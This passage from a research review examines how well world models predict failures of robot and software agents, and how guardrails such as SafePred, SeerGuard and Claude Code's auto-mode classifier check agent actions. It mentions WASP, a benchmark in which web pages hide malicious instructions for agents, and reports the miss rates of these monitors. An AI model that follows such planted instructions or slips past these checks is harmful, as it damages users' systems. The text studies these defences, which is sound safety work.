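The models that took joint commands preserved between 13% and 49% of the failures. Those that took a sentence mostly did better, partly because the sentence could reveal the outcome. One sentence stated that the robot lets go of the apple before reaching the crate. Cosmos-GR1 14B took both kinds of input and preserved twice as many failures with sentences as with joint commands. An agent that consults a world model doesn't know the outcome yet, so the results for joint commands are the better guide. Some sentences didn't describe a failure at all. The one for overshooting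 describes a robot that corrects its position and then grasps the object, so a video of a success would match it.

All these scores are rough. They appear to come from about 39 altered actions per model, which implies a margin of error of 10 to 16 points. The benchmark also labels every altered action a failure without running it to check.

The benchmark measures predicted success indirectly. An automated judge compares late frames from two predictions, one for the altered commands and one for the original commands. If most of the frames look the same, the prediction for the altered commands counts as optimistic. The judge agreed with human annotators on 88% of 294 clear-cut cases, but it identified only a third of Happy Horse's optimistic predictions, so that model's score is probably too high. Wan 2.1's score may also be too high. Yang and colleagues warned after a pilot study that its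 videos were often too poor to show a recognisable success, and an incoherent video looks different from the prediction for the original commands even if it does not show a failure.

A world model that scored as low as DreamDojo-GR1 would be nearly useless as a safety check. DreamDojo-GR1 showed 8% of the normal tasks failing, and those count as false alarms. In the running example, at a cost ratio of 500, the agent would lose about 5,000 with no check, about 4,650 with a model that had the 2B version's error rates, and about 5,160 with one that had the 14B version's, so it would do better to ignore the latter.

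The benchmark generates only one video per action, so it misses some of the information an agent could get from a model. If a model gives an action a 5% chance of failing, a single video will usually show a success, although 5% is far above the stopping threshold of 0.2%. The agent could generate many videos and count the failures, but if the risk is at the threshold, it would need about 1,500 videos to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, by the rule of three.

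### Why success rates did not reveal the errors

Researchers also use world models to estimate how often a robot policy will succeed before they try it on a robot. The world model generates an image, the policy responds with an action, the world model generates the next image, and so on until the task ends. Researchers usually check these estimates by testing whether policies that succeed more often in reality also succeed more often in the generated world.

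*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang et al., 2026) instead checked whether policies fail in world models for the same reasons, at the same stages and under the same conditions as they do in simulators and on a real robot. It used 20 two-armed tasks in the RoboTwin simulator, ten one-armed tasks in the LIBERO simulator, and two tasks on a real humanoid robot. Each policy attempted each task 50 times, for a total of 6,900 runs. The researchers then ran matching trials in the world models.

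Experts sorted the failures into planning errors, such as reaching for the wrong object, and execution errors, such as dropping the right one. In RoboTwin, the seven world models' predicted frequencies of these errors were off by an average of 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points. Running the simulator a second time changed the frequencies by only 6.1 points, so chance explains little of the gap. The researchers could test only six of the models elsewhere, and those were off by 27 to 38 points in LIBERO and by 9 to 24 points on the real robot.

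The models also predicted failures at the wrong stage. When arranging blocks by size, one policy failed while grasping the small block in 66% of runs and while placing a block in 16%. DreamDojo predicted 6% for grasping and 46% for placing. Someone who relied on it would have tried to improve how the policy places blocks instead of how it grasps them.

The next table shows how well each world model tracked differences between the five RoboTwin policies. A correlation of 1 would be perfect.

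| | Success rate | Failures at each stage |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator, run again | 0.942 | 0.903 |
| DW05 | 0.597 | 0.052 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 0.260 | −0.004 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.173 | 0.095 |
| A2World | 0.043 | −0.061 |
| BWM | 0.039 | 0.045 |
| Cosmos-Predict-2.5 | −0.083 | −0.046 |
| DreamDojo | −0.307 | −0.123 |

DW05 predicted moderately well which policies succeed more often, but it had almost no ability to predict where they fail. A success rate doesn't show which runs failed. Suppose a policy fails in 30 of 100 scenes, and a world model also predicts 30 failures, but all in other scenes. Both success rates are 70%, yet the model has missed every failure and raised 30 false alarms. A correlation between success rates is an even weaker check, because it doesn't change if the model overestimates every policy's success rate by the same amount.

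Most of the models failed the weaker check too: five of the seven had a success-rate correlation below 0.2. DW05 is therefore the only clear case of a model that looked fairly reliable by the usual standard. The correlations are also noisy because there were only five policies. Zhang and colleagues compare totals, so even a model that got every frequency right might not predict which particular runs would fail, which is what an agent needs to know when deciding whether to act.

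### Small changes that turn success into failure

WorldFailBench also tests whether a model can predict when a small change in the scene will make a policy fail. The researchers moved, rotated or resized one object in steps and ran the policy ten times at each setting. In each simulator, they kept 60 pairs of neighbouring settings whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points, then measured those rates again with new runs.

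In one RoboTwin pair, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees reduced a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven world models predicted a higher success rate, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points. Across all the RoboTwin pairs, the predicted change was too small in 400 of 420 comparisons (95.2%).

That figure overstates the problem somewhat. When the true rate falls from 100% to 0%, a model can only err by predicting too small a fall. The researchers also chose the pairs because success changed sharply there in the simulator. If a world model predicted the same sharp change a few centimetres away, it would show little change at the chosen pair. The 420 comparisons reuse the same 60 pairs, so they are not independent.

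But none of this explains why the models often misjudged even which setting was worse. The best model for each kind of change identified the worse setting about 69% of the time for position, 59% for orientation and 76% for size. Repeated simulator runs identified it at least 95% of the time.

Many of the errors in LIBERO were pessimistic, including some that understated a change in success rate. When a book's rotation went from 40 to 50 degrees, one policy's success rate fell from 100% to 70%, but three world models predicted 0% at both settings. In another task, the three policies failed to grasp a container of soup in 18% to 36% of runs, while DreamDojo predicted that they would fail at this step in at least 98%. An agent that relied on these predictions would get more false alarms than misses.

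### Error messages and silent damage

For agents that use software, the relevant evidence comes from *GLOBEBENCH* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether 20 language models could predict an environment's response from the history of a session and a final action. The 1,632 tasks cover code, business software, games, mathematics and science, and dialogue. The researchers executed the actions to get the correct answers, and a prediction passes only if every value in it is right. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed the most tasks, 49.57%. Qwen-AgentWorld, trained specifically for this kind of prediction, passed 14.46%, and every model failed on the same 631 tasks.

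The models passed 53.16% of the tasks in which the correct response was an error or a refusal, compared with 16.16% of tasks in which the action went through. They predicted an error for only 1.21% of the actions that went through, so they weren't just guessing that actions would fail. These rates count declining to answer as a failure, and four Claude models often declined because of their safeguards against cyberattacks. Claude Opus 5.5 was right on 91 of the 94 error tasks it answered.

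The models predict errors about as well as they predict comparable successes, although this result looks like the opposite of optimism. The two groups of tasks are very different, since almost all the error tasks were short and left the environment unchanged, while many of the others asked for long outputs that depended on hundreds of earlier steps. Within the templates that generated both types of task, the gap shrank to 4.57 points. DreamDojo-GR1, by contrast, showed 92% of normal tasks succeeding but preserved less than a quarter of the failures.

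Optimistic mistakes do occur in text. In one game, Qwen 3.8 Max predicted that an item would be crafted successfully, but the attempt failed because earlier turns had used up the crafting quota. The prediction was plausible for that action alone but did not account for a limit set eleven turns earlier.

An error message is usually a mild failure, however. If a command returns "permission denied", normally nothing has changed, and the agent can read the message and try something else. Nothing changed in 153 of the 155 error tasks in GlobeBench. But a command that deletes the wrong branches reports success, so to warn the agent, a world model has to predict what else the command changes and whether anyone will mind.

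GlobeBench seems to show that current world models are very bad at predicting failures. The models passed 43.49% of tasks in which the action changed nothing, but only 5.10% of tasks in which it changed something the action didn't name. For example, deleting a customer's record might also remove that customer's orders.

But the low figure comes almost entirely from one type of task. Of the 977 tasks in that group, 945 are long audits, which the researchers placed there without measuring what the final action changed. In one audit, the model must determine which requests to alter a resource should be allowed. The answer depends on a number that was set or changed 49 times over 720 turns but never displayed. Grok 4.6 applied the rules correctly, but to 262 instead of the true value of 89, so it failed. The audit tests memory and calculation far more than awareness of side effects.

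For 24 tasks in the group, the researchers compared the environment before and after an action and confirmed that something unnamed had changed. The models passed 51.88% of these, slightly more than when nothing changed. They passed 38.28% of 32 tasks that test whether a model traces an action's side effects to everything they affect. These samples are small, but they don't suggest that side effects are almost impossible to predict.

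An action can also do damage even when it returns an error message. If a batch of deletions stops halfway, some systems undo the whole batch, while others keep the deletions already made. GlobeBench has 71 tasks about such partial failures. The models passed 25.35% of them on average, although GPT-6 Astra passed every one.

None of these tasks requires a model to judge whether a change is harmful. Language models' ability to predict silent damage is therefore largely untested, even though this kind of failure matters most for an agent with access to a live system.

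### Whether training on successes causes optimism

Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, because the people who assemble them tend to leave failures out. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is why world models are optimistic. They describe a model's prediction as the product of two parts:

p(video | image, action) ∝ p_prior(video | image) × p_residual(video | image, action)

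The prior is what usually follows from the opening image, and the residual adjusts it for the action. If 99% of the training videos that begin with a hand near an apple end with the apple in the crate, the prior odds of success are 99 to 1. The model then assigns failure a higher probability than success only if the action favours failure by more than 99 to 1.

A strong expectation of success is reasonable when most actions succeed, but it makes predictions too optimistic when the model gives too little weight to clear signs that an action will fail.

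The main evidence comes from comparing DreamDojo 2B before and after further training on successful GR-1 recordings. The share of normal tasks it completed rose from 14% to 92%, but the share of failures it preserved fell from 48.7% to 23.1% (from about 19 of 39 to 9 of 39). The 14B version preserved 12.8% of failures both before and after the same training, so the drop appeared at only one of the two sizes.

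The two scores for the 2B version also measure somewhat different things. Before the further training, most of its videos of normal actions showed the task unfinished. A video of an altered action could therefore differ from the normal one, and so count as a preserved failure, even if the model had not predicted that the alteration would cause a failure.

Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025) report more encouraging results in *WMPO*, where they trained robot policies inside a world model. They expected that a world model trained only on expert demonstrations could not simulate failures, so they fine-tuned theirs on the policy's own attempts. Many of those attempts failed, since the policy's success rate was between 20% and 47% on four simulated tasks, and 53% on a real robot that had to fit a square onto a stick with 5 mm of clearance.

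The resulting world model correctly predicted that a misaligned square wouldn't go onto the stick, but it missed another failure in which the square got stuck at the last moment. The paper describes such misses as "relatively rare on the validation set". It gives no rate and no comparison with a world model that wasn't fine-tuned, so the result is weak evidence that the failed attempts improved the predictions. Failures were also very common in this setting, and a model that learns from dozens of them may still miss a kind of failure that occurs once in a thousand actions.

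The pessimism in LIBERO is harder to explain by a shortage of failures. All the world models in WorldFailBench had 60,000 steps of further training on expert data, yet several predicted far too many failures in LIBERO. This may be because flaws in the generated images lead the policy to make mistakes that it wouldn't make in the simulator.

Models may also appear optimistic in MiraBench simply because they ignore the action. A model that does this will generate nearly the same video for the original and altered commands, and the benchmark will count that as optimism. Ignoring the action would also explain why some models in WorldFailBench predicted almost no change when a small movement of an object made a policy fail.

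None of these studies trained the same model on different proportions of failures while keeping the amount of data fixed, which would be the most direct test. Another test would give the model two actions, one that works and one that doesn't, in scenes where attempts usually fail. A model biased towards success would tend to predict success for both, while a model that ignores actions would tend to predict failure for both. More examples of failure should help with a bias towards success, but a model that ignores actions needs examples in which different actions from the same starting point lead to different results.

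## Training and designing a model to predict failures

A builder can improve a world model's predictions of failures by changing its training data, the weight of each example, the form of its predictions or its internal representation. These changes may cause more false alarms, distort the predicted probabilities or worsen the agent's performance at its task.

### Making failures out of successes

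Robot recordings usually show one action per situation, so a model can fit them without learning how a different action would have turned out. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that when every situation comes with a single action, a simplified predictor of success and failure can fit the data equally well whether or not it uses the action. Using the action does improve the fit once the data include pairs in which one action succeeds and another fails from the same starting point. A predictor that ignores actions must give both the same chance of success, so its best prediction is 50%, for a log loss of 0.69 per example. A predictor that uses the action can get that loss close to zero.

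Xu and colleagues built a method called CureWM on this idea. It repairs an existing world model in four steps.

1. Take a successful demonstration and alter the robot's actions from some point onwards, leaving everything before that point unchanged. The alterations are the six kinds from MiraBench, such as a weaker grip, each at several levels of severity.
2. Execute the altered actions in a simulator or on a real robot, and record whether the task succeeds.
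3. Keep both the failures and the successes, but drop any kind of alteration whose failure rate falls as its severity rises.
4. Fine-tune the model on these replays together with its original data, without changing its architecture or training objective. If the model predicts a value for each action, failed replays get a target of zero.

The second step matters because most of the altered actions still worked. Of the 822 replays added to the training data, 580 were successes, and even at the highest severity only 158 of 336 test replays failed. When Xu and colleagues labelled every altered action a failure, the resulting model missed only 10.3% of the training failures, compared with 16.9% for CureWM. But it predicted low values across the board, giving even successful actions an average of only 0.147 out of 1. On new cases it missed 57.9% of failures, compared with 30.2% for CureWM.

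The main test used Cosmos Policy, a single network that chooses a robot's actions, predicts the resulting images and estimates how well the task will go. The table compares CureWM with a baseline trained for the same number of steps on only the original data. Optimism is the share of failing actions with a predicted value above 0.5, or the miss rate at that threshold. The added replays came only from LIBERO-Goal, so the other three sets of tasks test whether the repair transfers.

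| Tasks | Optimism | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 79.6% → 30.2% | 0.495 → 0.743 | 31.0% → 38.0% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 64.0% → 47.7% | 0.522 → 0.629 | 36.3% → 35.0% |
| LIBERO-Object | 53.9% → 37.4% | 0.466 → 0.587 | 57.4% → 59.4% |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% → 2.5% | 0.483 → 0.493 | 99.1% → 99.4% |

On LIBERO-Goal, the baseline ranked failing and successful actions no better than chance, while CureWM ranked them moderately well. The 30.2% is the best of four training runs, which averaged 37.9%. Most of the test demonstrations also appeared, unaltered, in the original training data, and only 53 of 484 test failures came from demonstrations new to the model.

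The LIBERO-10 results show why low optimism is a poor goal by itself. The model missed only 2.5% of failures, both before and after the repair, because it predicted failure for almost everything, including 99.4% of the successful actions. Its AUROC was 0.493, so it distinguished failures from successes no better than chance. As in the forecaster's dilemma, it would have looked nearly perfect on a test that contained only failures.

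The repair also worked better for some kinds of failure than others. For a weak grip, AUROC rose from 0.45 to 0.86 with almost no extra false alarms. For a tilted wrist, it rose from 0.41 to 0.72, but the false alarm rate also rose, from 35% to 68%. For an overshooting arm and for wobbling, the model ranked actions no better than before.

If CureWM had the same error rates in the running example as on LIBERO-Goal, it would not be worth using. At a cost ratio of 500, the agent would lose about 5,300 with CureWM, compared with 7,070 with the baseline and 5,000 with no check. However, the test's threshold of 0.5 is only a convention, and a threshold chosen for this cost ratio might do better.

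Builders could instead collect failures as they happen, but a competent policy produces few. In 8,000 attempts at the LIBERO-Goal tasks, the original policy failed 238 times, and over 60% of those failures were on two of the ten tasks. Xu and colleagues trained one model on 140 of these fresh failures and another on 140 counterfactual failures, made by altering successes. They matched the two sets by task and kept the successful replays and the amount of training the same. The average predicted value of successful actions exceeded that of failing ones by 0.124 in the model trained on counterfactual failures, 0.014 in the one trained on fresh failures, and 0.003 in a model trained on neither. Fresh failures reduced optimism from 79.3% to 66.9%, but mostly by lowering the predicted value of every action.

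The comparison favoured the counterfactual failures because all the test failures came from the same kinds of alteration. In use, an agent would encounter failures more like the fresh ones.

Training on failures can also make the agent worse at its tasks. On LIBERO, the average success rate barely changed (96.6% with CureWM and 96.8% for the baseline). But in RoboCasa, a simulator of household tasks, 5,000 steps of training on failed and successful grasps reduced the robot's success at opening a drawer from 28 of 30 attempts to 17, and at closing a double door from 30 to 23. Most of the loss had disappeared after 20,000 steps. One likely cause is that Cosmos Policy chooses actions with the same network that predicts outcomes, so failed replays also teach it to imitate failing actions. When Xu and colleagues removed that part of the training signal, the robot closed the door in all 30 attempts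 again, though it opened the drawer in only 20. Keeping the world model separate from the policy should avoid this problem.

The method also worked on a real robot arm that moved a cup. In two tests, the model generated success-like videos for 27 of 30 failing actions before the repair and 10 of 30 after it. But repairing the model's predictions for cups didn't clearly improve its predictions for cubes.

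For a software agent, the equivalent would be to alter a command that worked, run it in a disposable copy of the system and record the damage. This would work for failures that a program can check, such as a missing table or a broken build. It would not produce examples of failures such as deleting a branch that a colleague still needs, because the copy doesn't include the people who use the system.

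### Oversampling and how to correct it

Once builders have some examples of failures, they often increase the share of failures in the training data. Oversampling repeats the rare examples, and undersampling discards common ones. SMOTE, a method from 2002, creates artificial rare examples by interpolating between real ones. One practical reason to use these methods is that neural networks learn from small batches, which may otherwise contain no failures. If 0.1% of actions fail, a random batch of 256 actions would include a failure only about 23% of the time.

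The drawback is that the model learns the wrong base rate. If the builder repeats each failure r times, an action with a true failure probability p gets a forecast p′ with r times the odds:

p′/(1 − p′) = r × p/(1 − p)

The builder corrects the forecast by dividing its odds by r. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, there are 999 safe actions for each failure, so balancing the training set requires r = 999. A forecast of 0.5 has odds of 1, so the corrected odds are 1/999, a probability of 0.001. A forecast of 0.9 becomes about 0.009. Without the correction, an agent that kept the stopping threshold of 0.002 would stop any action whose true risk exceeded about two in a million.

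Political scientists met this problem in the study of war. In *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, King and Zeng (2001) consider events that are dozens to thousands of times rarer than non-events. When data are costly to gather, researchers might collect every year in which two countries fought but only a random selection of the peaceful years, since extra peaceful years add little information. They then correct the estimates, either by shifting the intercept of the logistic regression, which is the same as dividing the odds by a constant, or by weighting the observations back to their natural proportions. King and Zeng also warn that ordinary logistic regression can sharply underestimate the probability of rare events, so a builder can't assume that forecasts will be calibrated even without undersampling.

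Resampling the training data distorts a model's predicted probabilities and often adds little else. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* tested undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE on logistic regression, in simulations and in a case study of ovarian cancer. All three made the model strongly overestimate the probability of the rare outcome, and none improved AUROC. The resampled models caught more of the rare cases, but lowering the probability threshold for predicting the rare outcome had a similar effect.

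*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) ran a comparison on two methods that combine many decision trees, using five public datasets. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

| Training | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered data | 0.052 | 0.850 |
| Class weights | 0.058 | 0.861 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.867 |
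| Oversampling | 0.064 | 0.863 |
| Undersampling | 0.186 | 0.839 |
| SMOTE, then recalibration | 0.021 | 0.848 |

In Liu's study, oversampling and SMOTE improved the ranking slightly. Undersampling did the most damage, especially on the dataset with 70 common cases for each rare one, where it raised the calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the roughly 50 training examples that undersampling left, because a control with equally few examples did just as badly. But the control was also balanced, so it had the same false base rate, and the comparison can't show whether the error came mainly from that or from the small training set.

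Dividing the odds works only if resampling changed nothing but the proportion of failures. SMOTE also changes what the failures look like, and Liu found that the formula didn't correct the forecasts of models trained with it. The alternative is to fit a correction to held-out data with natural proportions, usually with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from the model's scores to the observed outcomes. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford, 2024) shows that this isn't always valid either, but may be appropriate if Platt scaling would also have calibrated the same model trained on all the data.

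Even the exact formula can magnify small errors. *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024) compared two sets of decision trees trained on the same undersampled data. Their highest forecasts were 0.984 and 0.952, which the correction lowered to 0.649 and 0.373. A model trained on balanced data gives most dangerous actions forecasts close to 1, where a difference of 0.03 can become much larger after correction.

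Most of this evidence comes from problems much smaller than predicting an agent's environment. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) found more than 3,000 papers that propose a method of this kind. In the 73 experimental papers it examined closely, half of the datasets with a stated size had 800 or fewer cases, and half of those with a stated number of features had nine or fewer. A large neural network with millions of examples may respond differently to these methods.

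### Cost weights and worst-case training

Cost weighting multiplies the training loss by a fixed factor whenever an action fails. A weight of 500 distorts the forecasts in the same way as repeating each failure 500 times, so the same correction applies, with r = 500.

Heavy weights also make training depend on very few examples. The effective size of a weighted sample, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each example, is a common measure of how much information the sample holds. In the running example, a weight of 500 on the ten failures reduces the effective size from 10,000 to about 90. A single mislabelled failure would count as much in training as 500 safe actions.

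Another option is to train on the worst cases, whatever they are. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average loss over the worst share β of cases:

CVaR = min over t of { t + E[max(loss − t, 0)] / β }

The best t is the loss that separates the worst share β of examples from the rest. If β is 1%, the training objective depends only on the 1% of examples that the model currently predicts worst. A builder doesn't have to decide in advance which outcomes count as failures.

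CVaR training distorts probabilities too. Suppose a model has to give all 10,000 actions in the running example the same forecast. The average log loss is lowest at 0.001, the true base rate. At any forecast below 0.5, the 1% of cases with the highest loss are the ten failures and 90 safe actions. CVaR training minimizes the average loss over those 100 cases, which is lowest at a forecast of 0.1, a hundred times the true rate.

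The worst-predicted cases may have nothing to do with harm. A model that generates terminal output, for example, may do worst on commands that print random identifiers, which no model can predict. CVaR would then focus training on noise. To avoid this, the builder can apply CVaR to the losses that result from the agent's decisions instead of to the prediction error, but has to estimate those losses first.

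### Predicting consequences instead of screens

A builder can also change what the model predicts. The guardrail *SafePred* uses a language model as its world model to predict an action's consequences rather than reproduce the full next screen. Its prompt contains the proposed action, the task, the agent's plan, up to seven recent steps, a set of safety rules and a text description of the current screen. The model describes what the action will change immediately and how it will affect the rest of the task, including whether it creates an obstacle or can't be undone. It also lists any rules the action would break, and a fixed formula turns the list into a risk score.

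Suppose an agent setting up a Python project proposes changing the Python version for the whole computer. The project will then run, so the next screen will look fine, but other programs that depend on the old version will break. SafePred predicts such delayed effects in a single description rather than simulating many steps in sequence, because the simulated screens would drift away from reality. If the risk score is too high, the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action.

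The researchers tested SafePred with GPT-4o as the agent on 100 tasks from OS-Harm, a benchmark of dangerous situations in desktop software, and on WASP, in which web pages contain hidden malicious instructions. HarmonyGuard is an earlier guardrail that judges an action from the current situation without predicting its consequences.

| | OS-Harm: rules followed | OS-Harm: task completed | WASP: rules followed | WASP: task completed |
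|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 87% | 22% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93% | 24% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99% | 35% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

The agent became both safer and more successful, which is unusual for a guardrail. Much of this improvement seems to come from the feedback, since SafePred was only slightly more accurate than HarmonyGuard (90.6% versus 89.5%) when the task was just to label individual steps in WASP as safe or unsafe.

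The evidence that long-term prediction helps is weak. The paper reports an ablation, which removes one component at a time, on the 44 OS-Harm tasks with delayed risks. Its table gives the full system a success rate of 35%, but that figure appears to cover all 100 tasks. The paper's other results imply that the full system completed 11 of the 44 tasks and followed the rules in all 44. Without long-term prediction, it completed 10 and followed the rules in 41, the same as with no guardrail. Long-term prediction therefore accounts for one extra success and three fewer violations. A language model judged the outcomes, and differences this small could come from its mistakes.

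With the guardrail, each task used an average of 248,000 tokens, or pieces of text, compared with 133,000 without it, and took about three times as long. A much smaller world model, trained on about 1,400 predictions by larger ones, kept only part of the benefit. With it, the agent followed the rules in 94% of OS-Harm tasks and completed 23%. The experiments didn't include a version that predicts the whole next screen, so they can't show whether concentrating on consequences was better than predicting everything.

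### Training prediction and risk assessment together

*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that comparison. The system protects agents that operate mobile phones. It first rejects openly malicious instructions. Then, before each action, its world model takes the current screen as input and generates a one- or two-sentence description of the next screen, a safe or unsafe label for the action, and a reason.

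The researchers fine-tuned one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, for both jobs. Of its 148,000 training examples, 48,000 were yes-or-no questions about the next screen, 59,000 were general texts about safe and unsafe requests, and 33,000 were phone interactions with safety labels. The other 8,000 were written descriptions of risky and safe actions in popular apps, which the researchers added because real recordings of dangerous phone use are scarce.

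Comparing three versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model shows what the safety data may have contributed. The second column of the table gives accuracy on questions about the next screen. The last two columns give results from 204 recorded phone sessions, half of them unsafe.

| Model | Next-screen accuracy | Unsafe sessions caught | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-VL | 70.2% | 63.7% | 69.9% |
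| Trained to predict screens only | 71.4% | 51.0% | 71.2% |
| SeerGuard's model | 76.2% | 79.4% | 66.4% |

The model trained only to predict screens got slightly better at that but caught fewer dangers than before. Training a model to do both improved its performance on both tasks. If the fourth premise applied here, the added training on risk should have reduced accuracy on ordinary screens, but it didn't. However, the two fine-tuned models learned from different data, so the improvement may come more from the quality or quantity of the examples than from combining the tasks.

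The drawback appears when the model is used. MobileSafetyBench has 150 high-risk tasks, which an agent should refuse, and 100 low-risk ones, which it should complete. The counts below follow from the combined scores in the paper, and each arrow shows the change from adding SeerGuard.

| Agent | High-risk tasks completed | Low-risk tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 56 → 19 | 92 → 65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69 → 24 | 93 → 69 |
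| Qwen3-VL | 65 → 19 | 42 → 34 |

For GPT-5.1, SeerGuard prevented 37 harmful completions and lost 27 harmless ones. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends partly on how common high-risk tasks are, and they make up 60% of the benchmark. If only one task in 100 were high-risk, the guard would be worthwhile only if a harmful completion were at least 108 times as bad as a lost harmless one. At one in 1,000, it would have to be about 1,090 times as bad.

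The special training made the guard better at distinguishing harmful tasks from low-risk ones. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the Qwen3-VL agent refused 17 low-risk tasks with the trained guard and 29 with the original Qwen3-VL as guard, while completing about the same number of harmful tasks (19 and 21). Checking each action mattered much more than screening instructions. With screening alone, the agent completed 57 harmful tasks.

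Yu and colleagues also varied the training mix. When they used 6.8 safe examples for each unsafe one instead of two, the share of unsafe sessions the model caught fell from 79.4% to 72.5%, and the share of its alarms that were correct rose from 64.3% to 67.9%. We would expect this pattern if the mix had only moved the threshold, although the two mixes also differed in other ways. The model gives a yes-or-no label, so the paper reports no AUROC that could show whether more than the threshold changed. For the same reason, a builder can't set a threshold based on how bad each kind of error is without first extracting a probability from the model and calibrating it.

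### Adding a failure detector to a general model

Another design leaves the world model's training objective alone and adds separate parts that deal with failure. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, call theirs a latent safety filter. They train a world model on a mixture of good, random and unsafe robot behaviour. They then train a classifier that looks at the model's compressed state, z, and gives it a safety margin ℓ(z), which is negative if a failure has occurred. Finally, they simulate actions inside the world model to learn a value

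V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions of E[V(z′)] }

where z′ is the next state. If the future were certain, V would be the lowest safety margin that the robot would meet from then on, provided it always took the safest action. A negative V means that the robot can no longer avoid failing, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Before each action, the filter predicts the next state and substitutes the safest action if V there would be too low.

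In the formula, E is an average over possible next states, so a rare disaster can have little effect on it. Nakamura and colleagues note that a builder could instead use CVaR, which averages only the worst outcomes, or the worst of several simulated outcomes. For example, if an action has a 1% chance of losing 500 and otherwise loses nothing, its average loss is 5, but its average loss over the worst 5% of outcomes is 100.

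In one simulated task, a robot had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. It knocked one over in 36% of 50 attempts without the filter and 20% with it. It completed the task in all the other attempts. An alternative filter used the same world model and failure classifier but estimated the chance of a future failure. At its stricter setting, it had a similar failure rate, 22%, but left 70% of the attempts unfinished. Both filters had the same failure information, so the difference must come from how they used it.

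The filter can only prevent failures that its world model can predict. For a test in which a real robot picked up an open bag of sweets, the researchers recorded 1,300 attempts, including 150 spills. The filter reduced spills by a poorly trained policy from 11 of 15 attempts to 4. It also worked on bags of other colours but did not prevent spills from two kinds of bag made of stiffer material. In a driving simulation, the researchers omitted right turns from the world model's training data. The filter then raised false alarms wherever the car needed to turn right to avoid an obstacle.

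### Building risk into the representation

A detector can't use information that the world model has thrown away. Ma and colleagues therefore want risk to shape the model's internal representation from the start. In their risk-informed world model, one network encodes the history of observations and several others use that encoding to make different predictions. They suggest training everything together on a joint loss:

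L = L(dynamics) + λ₁L(value) + λ₂L(risk) + λ₃L(recovery)

The first term of the loss is the ordinary error in predicting what happens next. The others are the errors in predicting how good the outcome will be, how close it comes to danger and whether a specified backup controller could still recover. The builder sets the weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃, which determine how much the shared encoding serves each purpose. Decision-focused learning evaluates a model by its decisions, but this loss keeps an explicit term for accurate prediction.

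Ma and colleagues propose a branch-removal test to find out which predicted futures are worth modelling. The tester keeps the task, the candidate actions and the planning horizon fixed, deletes one possible future and checks whether the agent's decision changes. In the earlier database example, with a failure probability of 0.010, the risky update has an expected value of −0.1 and the cautious update has a value of 1. If the tester deletes the failure and gives its probability to success, the risky update's value rises to 10 and the agent switches to it, so the failure is worth modelling. Deleting a future that differs only in the wording of the confirmation message would not change the decision. The tester has to state where the deleted future's probability goes, because the agent would still choose the cautious update if the probability went to another equally bad failure.

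The test can miss important failures when the danger is spread over many of them. Suppose the same 0.010 probability is split evenly among ten different failures, each with a probability of 0.001. Deleting any one of them raises the value of the risky update only to 0.91, still below the cautious option's 1. Each failure would seem unimportant, although together they determine which option is better. A tester would have to delete related failures as a group.

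The risk-informed world model is a proposal without experiments. Ma and colleagues give no values for the weights and no evidence about whether the extra terms would improve or worsen ordinary predictions. They acknowledge that better calibration can't address a hazard the model doesn't represent. The branch-removal test can't reveal such a hazard either, because a tester can delete only the futures that the model already generates.

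## Whether failure predictions improve what agents do

A world model can predict a failure correctly without preventing it, because the agent may ignore the warning or do the same damage another way. If the model predicts a share d of failures, and a warning averts the damage with probability a, the share of failures prevented is d × a. A model that predicts 90% of failures prevents 45% of them if half its warnings work. Predicting every failure would raise that to 50%, while getting 90% of the warnings to work would raise it to 81%.

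### An automatic check in everyday use

Warnings nearly always take effect when the check can block an action by itself. The two-stage classifier in Claude Code's auto mode can do this, although it is not strictly a world model. The table applies its error rates, as measured by Anthropic, to the running example of 10,000 actions, 10 of which would fail.

| | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Expected misses | Expected false alarms | Loss at a cost ratio of 500 | Loss at a cost ratio of 2,000 |
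|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 100% | 0% | 10 | 0 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| First stage alone | 6.6% | 8.5% | 0.66 | 849 | 1,179 | 2,169 |
| Both stages | 17% | 0.4% | 1.7 | 40 | 890 | 3,440 |

Either version is far better than no check, but which of them is best depends on the cost ratio. If π is the base rate and c the cost ratio, the first stage alone has the lower expected loss when

0.066πc + 0.085(1 − π) < 0.17πc + 0.004(1 − π)

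which simplifies to

c > 0.78 × (1 − π)/π

At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the first stage alone is better once a failure is about 780 times as bad as an unnecessary stop. This break-even ratio is about 77 at a base rate of 1 in 100 and about 7,800 at 1 in 10,000.

These figures are rough. The base rate is an assumption, and the two error rates come from different datasets. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions. It measured misses on 52 dangerous actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, so the set leaves out any damage that nobody noticed. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the 17% miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%. The break-even point is even less certain, because it depends on only about five dangerous actions, which the first stage caught and the second stage released. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, it could plausibly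 be from about 400 to 1,900.

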